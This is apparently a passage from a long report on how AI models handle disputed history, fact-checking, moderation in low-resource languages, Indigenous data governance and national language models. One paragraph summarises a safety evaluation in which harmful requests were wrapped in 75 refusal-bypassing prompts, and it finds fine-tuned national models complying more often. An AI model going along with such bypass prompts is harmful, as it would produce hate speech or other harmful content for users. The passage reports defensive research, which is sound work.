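The two cases need different answers because the disputes differ. People who argue over insulin accept the same events but apply different criteria, while people who deny the Srebrenica genocide reject the events, or accept some killings and call them ordinary casualties of war. A model therefore has to identify which part of a story people dispute before it can choose how to present the dispute.

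Audits have to judge each claim separately, because a documented atrocity can have open questions around it. In 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but had not itself committed it. A reader can reasonably ask how much Belgrade knew and when. A model that treated every such question as denial would refuse to discuss real history.

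Ortu and colleagues wrote rules for their model judges that try to make this distinction. A text passes if it uses a different valid measure of suffering, such as total victims where the reference gives confirmed deaths. If a user asks for a debate, the text may include the revisionist arguments, but its conclusion or the weight of its evidence must favour the factual account. The rules are sensible apart from one serious flaw. They let the judges fail a text for understating the number of victims but not for overstating it. Inflated figures are also false, and deniers like to quote them as proof that the whole account is invented.

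Counting the sources on each side is a poor way to judge which account is true, because sources copy one another. Suppose two accounts seem equally likely at first, and each source is right four times in five on yes-or-no questions. One source then makes its account four times as likely to be true as false. Three sources that investigated separately and agree make it 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as likely, but ten newspapers that reprint one ministry's statement still make it only four times as likely. In the experiments with invented sources, models gave copies extra weight.

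Admissions by the accused side carry particular weight because people seldom admit to crimes their side did not commit. In 2004 a commission of the Bosnian Serb government acknowledged that Bosnian Serb forces had killed thousands of Bosniaks around Srebrenica. The Bosnian Serb parliament revoked the report in 2018, although no new evidence had undermined it. A model with information only on the current official position would present the matter as a disagreement between two governments. It would need the full sequence of events to show that the politics had changed while the evidence had stayed the same.

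A model can't rely on labels to tell true accounts from false ones. The Russian-adapted model in the Ukrainian audit gave better answers partly by calling false claims propaganda, but Russian courts have jailed people for spreading "false information" when they said that Russian soldiers had killed civilians in Bucha. A model that learned only from official labels could dismiss the true account. It needs to be able to say what the graves, satellite pictures or witnesses show, and why the claim of a staged massacre fails to explain that evidence.

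Some atrocities have no court record, no DNA evidence and almost no text in any widely spoken language, so a model has much less to go on. The accused government may have written most of what survives. Treating the lack of documents as evidence that nothing happened would reward anyone who destroyed records. The most a model can do is report what witnesses say and explain that the official papers come from the accused government and that nobody has opened the graves.

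## Reports from fact-checkers, moderators and newsrooms

Fact-checkers, moderators and journalists deal with whatever people post that day, in whatever spelling they use, while researchers who audit a model choose their own questions and usually know the right answers. Reports from this daily work therefore include failures that controlled tests leave out, though they rarely show how common a failure is or what caused it.

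### Where AI tools helped fact-checkers

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI is already helping fact-checkers* (2024) draws on a journalist's interviews with fact-checkers in Norway, Georgia and Ghana. AI helped them most with tasks that involve little language. Faktisk Verifiserbar, a Norwegian cooperative that verifies images from war zones, used one program to work out where photos were taken and another to identify tanks. ChatGPT wrote the code for a map of the Gaza images the cooperative had verified, but staff checked every point by hand because ChatGPT sometimes invents things. Henrik Brattli Vold, an adviser there, called ChatGPT a "terrific translator", although it occasionally replied in Danish or made mistakes about Norwegian matters. Norwegian is a favourable case for a small language because it has about five million speakers and a strong press.

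In Georgia, MythDetector staff labelled posts as false and a matching tool looked for similar ones. The tool could find posts that named the same politician or news outlet, but not posts on the same theme. The editor, Tamar Kintsurashvili, said this was because the tool had not been trained in Georgian. Her explanation is plausible, since a program can match a name without interpreting the sentence around it, but outsiders cannot check it because she could not share the mismatched posts.

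Rabiu Alhassan of GhanaFact would not use AI for fact-checks because he thought developers had built the tools on European and North American content. Ghana's main language is English, so he was mostly describing a gap in the tools' knowledge rather than in their language ability. These are three people's impressions of tools that have since improved a great deal.

Translation has a larger role in more recent accounts. Media Rights Agenda's *Poynter Institute Releases 2025 Fact-Checkers Report, Highlighting Crisis, Growth in Industry* summarises an International Fact-Checking Network survey in which fact-checkers reported using AI more, mainly to speed up research, translation and production. BECID, a Baltic centre that works against disinformation, has written rules for AI translation at the news company Delfi in Lithuania and Estonia and at Re:Baltica in Latvia. Under these rules, a program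 such as DeepL or ChatGPT drafts the translation of a fact-check, and a human editor corrects it.

Each of the three partners plans 144 fact-checks in its own language and 36 in Russian or English. At least 108 of the 144 will have no Russian or English version, and under the rules these will mostly concern local matters. This is a sensible use of editors' time, but a chatbot is least likely to find another source for local claims. A Russian speaker in Riga who asks a chatbot about a local rumour in Russian may never see the Latvian article that refutes it.

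For many languages, AI tools cannot produce even a usable draft. The Reuters Institute's *These pioneers are working to keep their countries’ languages alive* describes transcription tools as "essentially useless" for Philippine journalists who work in regional languages. One interviewee says they cannot use AI to process an interview or follow a town hall meeting. Much local knowledge is first shared in interviews and meetings, so the lack of usable transcription also limits the text that future models could learn from.

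Many fact-checking organisations are short of money. The network's survey covered 141 organisations in 71 countries, according to PressOnePH's *State of the Fact-Checkers* (2026). In Poynter's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), 45.3% of organisations said their revenue fell in 2025, and only 22.6% called their finances sustainable. PolitiFact's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges* (2026) cites a census that found active fact-checking projects in 70 languages, fewer than 1% of the world's total. Ten outlets opened in 2025 and three times as many closed. Closures also limit research, because experiments on real fact-checked claims can only cover languages that have fact-checkers.

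Some organisations that call themselves fact-checkers work for governments. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (2026), a commentary, describes Russian state-backed projects that use the language of fact-checking to dismiss accounts contradicting the official one. A system that treats the label "fact-check" as a sign of reliability would give these projects too much credibility, especially in a language with no independent fact-checker. The commentary proposes that AI show competing interpretations instead of giving verdicts. This would suit the dispute over insulin, but it could put a state project's claims about Bucha beside the documented account.

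### Posts taken down and posts left up

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, spent 18 months studying moderation in four low-resource languages, none of them small, starting with Elswah's *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024). *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares moderation in Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil and Quechua. The team surveyed 562 frequent social media users, interviewed 69 people (including moderators, company staff and content creators) and held discussions with 39 language technology specialists.

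| Language | Had content removed or restricted | Worried about being silenced by platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 57.8% | 76% |
| Quechua | 42.2% | 66% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 41.4% | 61% |
| Kiswahili | 22.4% | 65% |

The first column counts people instead of posts and includes justified removals, so it is not an error rate. Suppose every respondent had published 1,000 posts. If a platform removes each post with probability *p*, the chance that a user loses at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^1000. The Tamil figure then corresponds to about one removal in 1,160 posts, and the Kiswahili figure to one in 3,950. If Tamil speakers posted three or four times as often as Kiswahili speakers, the same removal rate per post could produce both figures. Local civil society groups also circulated the survey, and probably reached many people who had already had trouble with a platform.

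Respondents could rarely tell why a post had disappeared. About two thirds of the Tamil speakers who had lost content thought the platform wanted to silence them. They may be right in some cases, since governments in the region can demand removals, but a removal caused by a filter error would look the same to the user.

In interviews, Tamil speakers said that platforms left up caste-based abuse because the companies' American rules did not list caste among the grounds for harassment. Former Quechua moderators said that some harmful posts stayed up because the offensive terms had no Spanish equivalent and so broke no written rule. One user repeatedly reported harassing messages, but the platform left them up. When the user posted screenshots of the messages, the platform removed the screenshots.

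A platform's neglect of a language can also protect speech in it. Some Quechua speakers used Quechua to post things they expected the platform to restrict in Spanish. But users also reported more harassment when they wrote in Quechua, and the same neglect helps keep that harassment online.

### How a post reaches a reviewer

Companies often assume that someone who speaks one variety of a language can review posts in all of them. Elswah and colleagues found Tunisian moderators reviewing posts from the Gulf, and mostly Kenyans reviewing Kiswahili posts, including those from Tanzania. Some moderators in the Tamil study received posts machine-translated into English, and nobody told them the original language. Moderators said they handled 700 to 1,000 items a day. Over seven working hours, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds for each.

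A representative of one social media company said that the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. This makes the invented case of the Quechua widow more realistic, because a reviewer who sees only the Spanish cannot know that the translation dropped a hearsay ending. The study reports the translation step but no case of a dropped ending. Giving a model a clean Quechua sentence would not test that step, or how the system handles Tamil in Latin letters or Sheng, a fast-changing variety of Kiswahili that young people use.

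A wrong removal may come from the rule, the translation, the filter or a tired moderator. Interviews cannot show which one caused a particular removal, though the platform's own records might. Elswah and colleagues want companies to tell users whether a person or a program removed a post, and whether the program was trained in the post's language. More training text would solve only part of the problem. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on harmful content in the same four languages, and they also trace the failures to colonial biases and systemic problems.

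Local rules solve some of these problems and create others. TikTok allowed Kenyans to post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but removed such videos from Tanzania. One Indian company banned criticism in Tamil of Periyar, a thinker many in South India revere, but allowed the same criticism in other languages. Such a rule respects the local majority but silences Tamil speakers who disagree with it. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, instead assigns moderators by country as well as language and relies mainly on human moderators. Its users seem satisfied, but it has only three million.

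### Chatbots on the news in 14 languages

For the audit by the EBU and the BBC, broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity a shared set of 30 questions in May and June 2025, in 14 languages. The 271 journalists from the broadcasters who rated the 2,709 answers did not know which chatbot had written them. The EBU reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant fault.

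Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant faults in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had sourcing faults in 72% of its answers, compared with no more than 24% for any other chatbot. It often credited a claim to the broadcaster but linked to another site or gave no link. The EBU suspects the test's wording encouraged this, because each question asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible.

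According to the EBU press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), assistants do this "regardless of language or territory". Every broadcaster found faults, but the share of answers with significant faults ranged from 26% to 67%. Each broadcaster rated about 120 answers, so if the true rate were 45% everywhere, chance alone would put nearly all the broadcasters' shares between 36% and 54%. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain the full range, but some of the differences may come from how strict the journalists were. Four broadcasters rated answers in English, three in French and three in German, and comparing those that share a language would be a good way to estimate how much the raters matter.

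Answers in English were significantly more likely than those in other languages to include at least one link to a source, a measure that requires no judgement. This fits the Georgian broadcaster's complaint about English summaries, but it does not show that Georgian fared worse than French.

The questions also made it hard for chatbots to do badly in a small language, because they mostly concerned world news, such as Donald Trump's tariffs or the identity of the Pope, and the organisers chose subjects that most broadcasters had covered. Only 353 of the rated answers were to questions about local and national matters, which broadcasters had added themselves. The audit therefore shows far more about how chatbots explain American politics to Georgians than about how they report Georgian news.

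The open-ended format exposed a fault that multiple-choice tests cannot reveal. The Georgian broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the site, he had not. Small newsrooms don't cover most world events, so they are especially vulnerable to this mistake. If the Faroese newspaper had not yet heard about the polluted fjord, a chatbot could cite the paper as denying the pollution.

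Even this audit did not quite reproduce ordinary use, because broadcasters that normally block AI companies lifted the blocks while they collected the answers. The results are also ageing. The share of the BBC's answers with significant faults fell from 51% to 37% between an earlier study and this one. The EBU does not seem to have repeated the audit, and it was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

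### Falsehoods in Irish and about Irish

Roughly 70,000 people in Ireland speak Irish every day outside school. In *Understanding and Countering Dis/Misinformation from a Multilingual and Minority Language Perspective*, the report of the Dublin project MULTIDISIN, Erdocia and Walsh (2026) argue that speakers of small languages like Irish face a "protection gap". They write that falsehoods can circulate longest in languages with the fewest moderators, fact-checkers and language tools.

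The argument is plausible, but most of its figures are second-hand, since the project reviewed research and held five webinars and a workshop. A webinar speaker reported that one video platform employs more than 15,000 moderators for English and none for Irish. Erdocia and Walsh also write that a major platform spent about 87% of its budget for classifying misinformation on English-language content. The Reuters Institute, citing leaked Facebook documents, gives the same percentage as the share spent on the United States. The two shares aren't equivalent, since people in Britain and Nigeria also post in English and many Americans post in Spanish.

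Ireland is also unusual because nearly all Irish speakers read English, so a propagandist can reach them without writing in Irish. Erdocia and Walsh find more falsehoods about Irish than in it, such as fabricated evidence that outsiders are "overrunning" the Gaeltacht, the districts where Irish is the community language. An Irish-language filter would miss these. Faroese speakers, who also read Danish, may be in a similar position. Santali speakers in India were much more isolated and lacked reliable health information in their language during the Covid pandemic.

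The Pravda network has an Irish site too. Fact-checkers found it through informal contacts, because nobody systematically monitors what circulates in Irish. The site may have very few readers, but Erdocia and Walsh are also concerned that its text could end up in training data. The size of the protection gap is unknown because no one has counted the false stories in Irish, and anecdotes can't show whether it is large or small.

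A language's official status does not always match the need for information in it. Irish law requires some spending on public information in Irish but none in Polish, although Ireland has a large Polish community. The Journal, an Irish news site, translated explanatory articles into Polish and distributed them through Saturday schools, and teenagers took them home to their parents. The work stopped when the project ended.

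### Comparing models with people

None of these studies gave the same material to people and to models. The EBU's journalists rated answers by chatbots but not by other journalists. A reporter's two paragraphs on whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator might also lose marks for missing context. The EBU accepts that news organisations make such errors too, but says they have procedures for correcting them.

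A fair comparison of a human moderator with a program would need speakers from several regions to label a set of posts first. In an invented example, they decide that 50 of 1,000 Quechua posts break the rules. A moderator who speaks another variety removes 30 of the 50, along with 38 harmless posts. A program removes 35 of the 50, along with 95 harmless posts. The program catches more abuse but removes two and a half times as many harmless posts. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide, because a platform that removed nothing would score highest, at 95%, compared with 94.2% for the moderator and 89% for the program.

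Moderators' errors can also pass into the program, because companies use their decisions as training data. If Kenyan moderators misread Tanzanian posts, a filter trained on their decisions may repeat the mistake, and checking the filter against those same decisions would not reveal it. The speakers on the panel would sometimes disagree too, as did the experts who examined the Māori Pravda site.

Erdocia and Walsh describe guidelines for Ecuador's courts that suspend all use of AI in cases involving speakers of Kichwa or Shuar, two Indigenous languages, until a model demonstrably works as reliably in those languages as in Spanish. This protects people from a tool that mistranslates their testimony, but the rule doesn't compare the model with the interpreters available to the court. If a court has no competent Shuar interpreter, a model that is somewhat worse in Shuar than in Spanish might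 still give the speaker a better hearing. Testing the model against the court's interpreters would show whether it does.

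## Community-run data and national models

Ecuador's courts can test whether a model translates Shuar as well as a human interpreter, but the test doesn't show who gave a developer the recordings or whether Shuar speakers wanted a machine to learn from them. Some communities believe a people should control what models learn about them, even if an outside company could build a more accurate system. They have tried to take that control in several ways, from a radio station's licence to models that countries build for themselves.

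### A radio station's speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to five Māori tribes and has been on air since 1990. Its own history, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, describes an archive of thousands of hours of speech, much of it from elders who grew up with the language. Staff began transcribing the interviews by hand, with notes on local idioms, but found the work too slow for an archive that size. In 2018 the broadcaster won public money to teach computers Māori.

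A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with exact transcripts. The elders' recordings were not enough, so Te Hiku asked the public to read sentences aloud. More than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases in ten days, producing more than 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The tool is 92% accurate in Māori and 82% in speech that mixes Māori and English. If those figures count words, it gets about one Māori word in twelve wrong. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, said in a release from the public broadcaster RNZ that the tool does better in Māori than the big technology companies' tools.

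This is the clearest measured benefit of any community-run project here, but it is limited to transcription. The tool does not evaluate claims or sources. It could affect fairness indirectly, because transcribing an elder's interview produces text that people can search and that a later model could be trained on, if Te Hiku allows it.

Te Hiku calls itself the data's *kaitiaki*, or guardian, rather than its owner. Under its licence it manages the data by Māori custom and returns any benefit to the people the data came from. It does not publish the recordings. Anyone must sign a binding agreement before connecting their own software to its tools. The uses this agreement bans include surveillance, tracking people and building collections of Māori text or speech (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*). Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga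 License*, a community that sends in recordings keeps guardianship of them and decides whether Te Hiku may use them to improve the tool. Te Hiku contrasts this with Google's terms, which let Google make new products from what people upload.

The five tribes' trustees govern Te Hiku, and in 2013 a meeting of elders and other native speakers set its direction. Staff handle requests for data according to custom, and the licence includes no appeal process for people whose requests they refuse. A tribal member who disagrees has to persuade the elders or trustees, which may be hard for the 84% of members who live outside the region.

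Other dialect groups can build their own tools, but only if they have recordings, engineers and money. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* describes a synthetic voice that Te Taka Keegan and colleagues made for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. In Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026), Keegan argues that a single standard Māori loses much of the language's richness.

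A much smaller community has tried something similar. About 10,000 people in Papua New Guinea speak Hula. *Vavanagi* (2026) describes a platform on which volunteers translate English sentences into Hula and record their voices, and elders review the results. The community started and designed the project and governs the data. It plans to use the collection for translation and speech tools, but none is finished yet to evaluate. Review by elders should keep out the kind of nonsense that filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia. It could also keep out the Hula spoken by young people in the towns, where Tok Pisin, the national lingua franca, is displacing Hula.

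### Principles without a referee

Several Indigenous networks have tried to turn such practices into general rules. The best known are the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. The Alliance wrote them to complement the earlier FAIR principles, under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable.

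Suppose a museum holds recordings of Sámi *joik*, a form of song that often portrays a particular person. It could satisfy FAIR with a good catalogue, standard sound files and a clear licence. To satisfy CARE, it would also have to ask whether the families of the people portrayed consent, who would benefit if a company trained a music model on the recordings, and which Sámi body can refuse.

The principles do not name that body, and communities disagree about who can exercise the authority to control. In Finland, Sámi have argued for decades over who may join the electoral roll of their parliament. The principles also do not set up a tribunal, so a family that thinks the museum has ignored them can complain only to the museum, the press or an ordinary court.

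New Zealand has gone furthest in building institutions around such ideas. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) describes Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori network which holds that anyone using Māori data should answer to Māori law. Te Kāhui Raraunga, a trust that works for the national forum of tribal leaders, wrote a framework for AI in October 2025 and urged government agencies to adopt it, according to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025). The trust also runs a data platform, which tribes used during the Covid pandemic to find the neighbourhoods where few Māori had been vaccinated and send their outreach teams there. Kukutai gives no figure for how many more people were vaccinated as a result, but the tribes were using data for a purpose they chose.

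### The case for keeping knowledge out

Some holders of knowledge want less of it in models, however well the models would handle it, partly because of history. New Zealand's government suppressed the Māori language for decades, and Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* quotes Jones as saying that companies now want to "sell our language back to us as a service". Te Hiku has refused companies that offered to buy its data. It argues in its licence that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from openly published data, so publishing it would mainly help outsiders. Te Hiku describes that as a way of being colonised again.

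Guardians also have duties to the people in the recordings, their ancestors and their descendants. Many Māori consider *whakapapa*, or genealogy, sacred. It connects a person to forebears and to particular mountains and rivers. The Māori company Āhau makes software that stores encrypted genealogies on a family's own devices, with no central copy. From this point of view, it would be wrong for a chatbot to recite a stranger's genealogy, even accurately.

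*Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) accepts refusal as a legitimate choice for a community. Such refusal resembles Dotson's testimonial smothering, except that a better audience would not always end it. For example, someone who keeps a genealogy private because it is sacred probably wouldn't share it with a better chatbot.

Refusing to share knowledge has drawbacks, and Te Hiku's own history describes one of them. Knowledge that guardians keep from outsiders may also become unavailable to their own people, and then nobody passes it on. Refusal also limits what models can learn. If the herding families in the disputed valley keep their spring routes off the web, the tax roll becomes the only account a model has. A fair answer would mention that the families keep such knowledge private, but a model can do this only if somebody has published that they do. The digital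 labels that communities attach to items in museums and databases, which state conditions for use, could serve this purpose.

Scarcity also leads builders to use worse text. University of Waikato researchers collecting Māori text for a language model used the Māori Bible, old newspapers, parliamentary debates, and part of an English training set that they had put through Google Translate. Even a model that Māori researchers build may therefore learn some Māori that sounds translated.

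Refusal is also hard to enforce. Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, reports that OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. The Māori audio alone is more than four times as much as Te Hiku's volunteers read aloud. Te Hiku's language project asked where OpenAI had got its Indigenous data and who had given it the right to use it (quoted in Willison 2023). The licence binds only people who sign it, the museum labels have no legal force, and Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty.

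### UNESCO's data commons

A data commons is a middle course between open publication and refusal, in which a community jointly decides who may use its data and on what terms. On 22 September 2026 UNESCO, Microsoft and the GovLab, a research centre at New York University, held a meeting on the idea during the UN General Assembly. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports that the participants wanted Indigenous peoples to make decisions from the earliest stages of a system's design. The meeting created no binding rules, and Microsoft, one of its hosts, sells AI.

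The practical part is an incubator that gives five or six teams six months of training and mentoring. According to The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*, the teams will finish with proposals to show to funders, and the programme will not create any data commons. An earlier competition drew more than 175 entries, many of them about Indigenous languages, so demand far exceeds the number of places.

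Indigenous experts chosen by the programme's steering committee judge the applications. The launch statement requires projects to be Indigenous-led, but the application form of the New Commons Incubator also allows applications from outsiders who work closely with a community and have its written support. Every applicant needs a letter from an institution, but an applicant who identifies as Indigenous doesn't need one from the community. A team could therefore apply with a university's backing even if many of its own people opposed the project, and neither document includes a way for them to object.

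The organisers are aware of part of this problem. In *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a summary of their webinar, Verhulst, Harris and colleagues warn that governance arrangements can become a way to apply pressure from above. According to an essay from the media-literacy organisation IC4ML, some Indigenous scholars object to the word "commons" because settlers often took the land they call common. Activists outside such programmes still feel shut out. Rising Voices, which helped bring 47 Indigenous digital activists together in Mexico City in 2025, writes that Indigenous peoples remain absent from the places where others decide how to build and use AI (Rising Voices' *[Open call for participation] Artificial intelligence, accountability and Indigenous self-determination* (2026)). The incubator's first teams have not finished, so there is no benefit to measure yet.

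### What national models are for

Governments and companies make a similar argument for national models, which are supposed to support languages that American developers neglect, reduce dependence on foreign companies, and reflect each country's culture. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, which sells the chips these projects need, told a government summit in 2024 that such a system "codifies your culture".

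Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about culture in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*. They called a model sovereign if a domestic company or institution built it, its training data was chosen to reflect the country, and its makers presented it as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred models. They gave ten models multiple-choice questions from sources such as citizenship, school and civil-service exams. The table shows each sovereign model's percentage of correct answers on the test for its home country or region, beside the scores of two American models.

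| Test | Home model | Home model's score | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3 | 45.9 | 81.7 |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2 | 81.9 | 98.1 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7 | 37.9 | 87.6 |
| Korean | Exaone 7.8B | 44.8 | 37.9 | 87.6 |
| Thai | Typhoon 8B | 45.8 | 47.1 | 72.7 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama 8B | 61.4 | 62.4 | 95.0 |

Of the national models, only the Chinese one beat GPT-4o on its own country's test. Chae and colleagues conclude that domestic training data and domestic experts do not guarantee a better grasp of a country's culture. That is right, but GPT-4o also had a much larger budget, so comparing against it does not isolate the effect of local data. HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver, beat two other large models on the Korean test by 14 points or more (Mistral-123B scored 57.2 and Qwen2-72B 55.9), so its local training evidently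 helped.

Typhoon and Nordic-Llama allow a cleaner test because both are Llama 3 8B with further training. Neither improved on the original. The Norwegian scores are consistent with a test of 101 questions, on which Nordic-Llama and plain Llama would differ by one question. The gap between Typhoon and Llama in Thai is about three questions out of 227. Nordic-Llama also lost 14 points in English and 15 in Korean. The Estonian project, which gave a later Llama further training, gained 20 points on local trivia, but the two models adapted to African languages did badly on Nigerian facts. Further training evidently can help, but the results so far don't show that it reliably does.

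Fifteen native speakers, two or three for most languages, also rated the models' writing from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote it. On Norwegian questions about customs and manners, GPT-4o scored 5.0 for cultural fit and Nordic-Llama 1.8. In Korean, HyperClovaX scored lower than GPT-4o on such questions (4.3 to 4.8) but higher when continuing a passage from a Korean novel (4.7 to 4.3). With so few raters, these differences are only suggestive. Companies have since replaced most of these models, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on their successors.

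The safety results are more troubling. The researchers wrote ten harmful requests, on subjects including hate speech and sensitive history, and put each into 75 prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals. Llama 3 8B complied in 15.6% of cases, and Typhoon and Nordic-Llama complied about two to three times as often. Further training can weaken the refusals a developer built in, so a country that adapts a foreign model has to redo that work in its own language. The experiment used one method of attack, and others might rank the models differently.

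A company or a public agency decides what goes into a national model, and most of the developers in the study do not disclose their training data, so citizens can hardly check which newspapers or histories the model learned from. They can complain to the company or, in a democracy, to a member of parliament. Minorities can expect less from a national model than the word "national" implies. The Norwegian questions were in Bokmål, the more widely used of two written standards, and a model could score 100% on them without knowing any Northern Sámi.

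### The case for a Serbian model

In *Addressing Historical and Contemporary Inequalities in Low-Resource Languages*, Antonijević Ubois (2026) makes a more careful case for native models. She interviewed ten scholars and language-technology specialists about Serbian, which has several million speakers. They described small text collections, too little digitisation, restrictive copyright law and patchy institutional support. Developers therefore rely on poor web text and on multilingual models that carry over assumptions from other languages, which leaves Serbian underrepresented and misrepresented.

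Her remedy is a model built for the language, with historians, linguists and other humanities scholars helping to choose the text, test the results and govern the project. Scholars who know the archives could add good text that is not on the web, which would address a weakness in the projects that Chae and colleagues tested. Ten interviews can identify obstacles, but they can't show that a native model would give better answers. Expertise also doesn't determine how a model would cover Srebrenica. A Serbian team could include the court records and the survivors' testimony or leave them out as foreign or Bosniak material, and the model would write fluent Serbian either way.

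### A local Wikipedia under local control

Community-run data can be distorted even without a government or company in charge. Volunteers write every edition of Wikipedia and elect administrators, who can delete pages and block other editors. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the encyclopaedia, published an assessment of the Croatian edition that it had commissioned from an outside expert. The expert concluded that a group of administrators had effectively controlled the edition from at least 2011 to 2020 and had deliberately distorted its articles to favour a nationalist view of history.

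The worst distortions on Croatian Wikipedia concerned the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as an ally of Nazi Germany. The Ustasha murdered tens of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and Croatian opponents at the Jasenovac camp. The Croatian article presented Jasenovac as closer to a labour camp. In 2013 Croatia's education minister advised pupils not to rely on the site.

Unlike the Greenlandic edition, the Croatian one had fluent local editors, a large readership and elected officers, but it still misrepresented Croatia's history. Editors who objected had to appeal to the people they were complaining about, who blocked some of them. Volunteers from across Wikimedia's projects banned a leading administrator in 2020, about seven years after the complaints became public. The expert also partly blamed the existence of separate Bosnian, Croatian, Serbian and Serbo-Croatian editions.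 Their readers can understand one another, but the split left each edition with a smaller and more uniform group of editors. A Serbian-only language model would carry the same risk.

The case supports letting dissenters appeal to someone outside the local leadership. This is hard for Māori to accept because outside authorities took their land and suppressed their language, and data sovereignty is meant to end that kind of control. They might accept an appeal panel drawn from other Indigenous peoples, but not a government panel. The UNESCO incubator takes a small step in this direction by using Indigenous reviewers from several countries, though they judge applications, not grievances.

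### When the state owns the fact-checker

Gregory Asmolov of King's College London makes the strongest argument against national control in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*. He argues that control of models becomes control over what a society accepts as knowledge. A government whose own model also checks facts can label criticism as false on a large scale while appearing neutral. Russia has the components of such a system. A state-backed international fact-checking network already exists, the head of the state news agency TASS says that it uses AI to identify false information, and the government has begun drafting a ban on Western models. Asmolov treats the TASS claim as a sign of intent, not proof that the system works.

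Journalists' tests suggest that Russian chatbots heavily censor discussion of the war in Ukraine and also censor Chinese domestic politics, while Chinese chatbots restrict discussion of Russian politics. Two allied governments can in this way shield each other in each other's languages. Asmolov also predicts that democracies will build national models, each with its own assumptions, until citizens of neighbouring countries no longer share a basic set of facts to argue from.

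Asmolov has more evidence for the first half of his argument than for the second. Russia and China censored their media long before language models, and no study shows that a democracy's national model has pulled its citizens' beliefs away from their neighbours'. Relying on a few American models would not provide neutral common ground either, since their answers about China already vary with the language of the question. Estonia's benchmark for Russian propaganda is a national project that defends the facts of the 1940 annexation. The danger Asmolov describes depends on whether courts, journalists and opposition parties can contest a national model's output, which they cannot do in Russia.

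The argument applies less to Te Hiku, which has no police force and does not rate claims as true or false. Te Hiku withholds recordings under its licence, and people who dislike its tools can use others.

### Models that set out competing accounts

Asmolov proposes that AI systems stop acting as judges and instead separate each answer into claims that people can verify, interpretations they dispute, and the assumptions behind each interpretation. A system might present the interpretations and their assumptions as a debate between recognisable positions. He insists that this isn't relativism, since the verifiable claims are still settled by evidence. He thinks censors would find such a system harder to exploit, because it issues no single official verdict.

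Existing projects supply some parts of what Asmolov proposes. Community Notes, on the social network X, lets users add context to posts and shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Polis, a tool for public consultations, maps which statements unite or divide participants. Neither was designed for checking facts with a language model, and Asmolov calls his proposal's potential largely untested.

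Separating verified claims from disputed interpretations suits disputes over criteria, such as the credit for insulin or the meaning of "use" in the disputed valley. It works less well for Srebrenica, because somebody has to decide which group "the killings were genocide" belongs in, and a state that wanted to spread doubt would label it a disputed interpretation. Whoever sorts the claims has the power that giving a verdict would otherwise carry, and readers may notice it less.

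Who does the sorting would therefore matter as much as it does in a national model. Readers would need to see the evidence for each placement and be able to contest it, and a minority would need its account included even if few of its members write online. A method like Community Notes gives every side some influence, since a majority cannot publish a note by itself. But it needs enough raters on each side who read the language and are willing to volunteer their time. For a dispute between two herding districts, there might be a few dozen willing raters who read Northern Sámi, many of them related.
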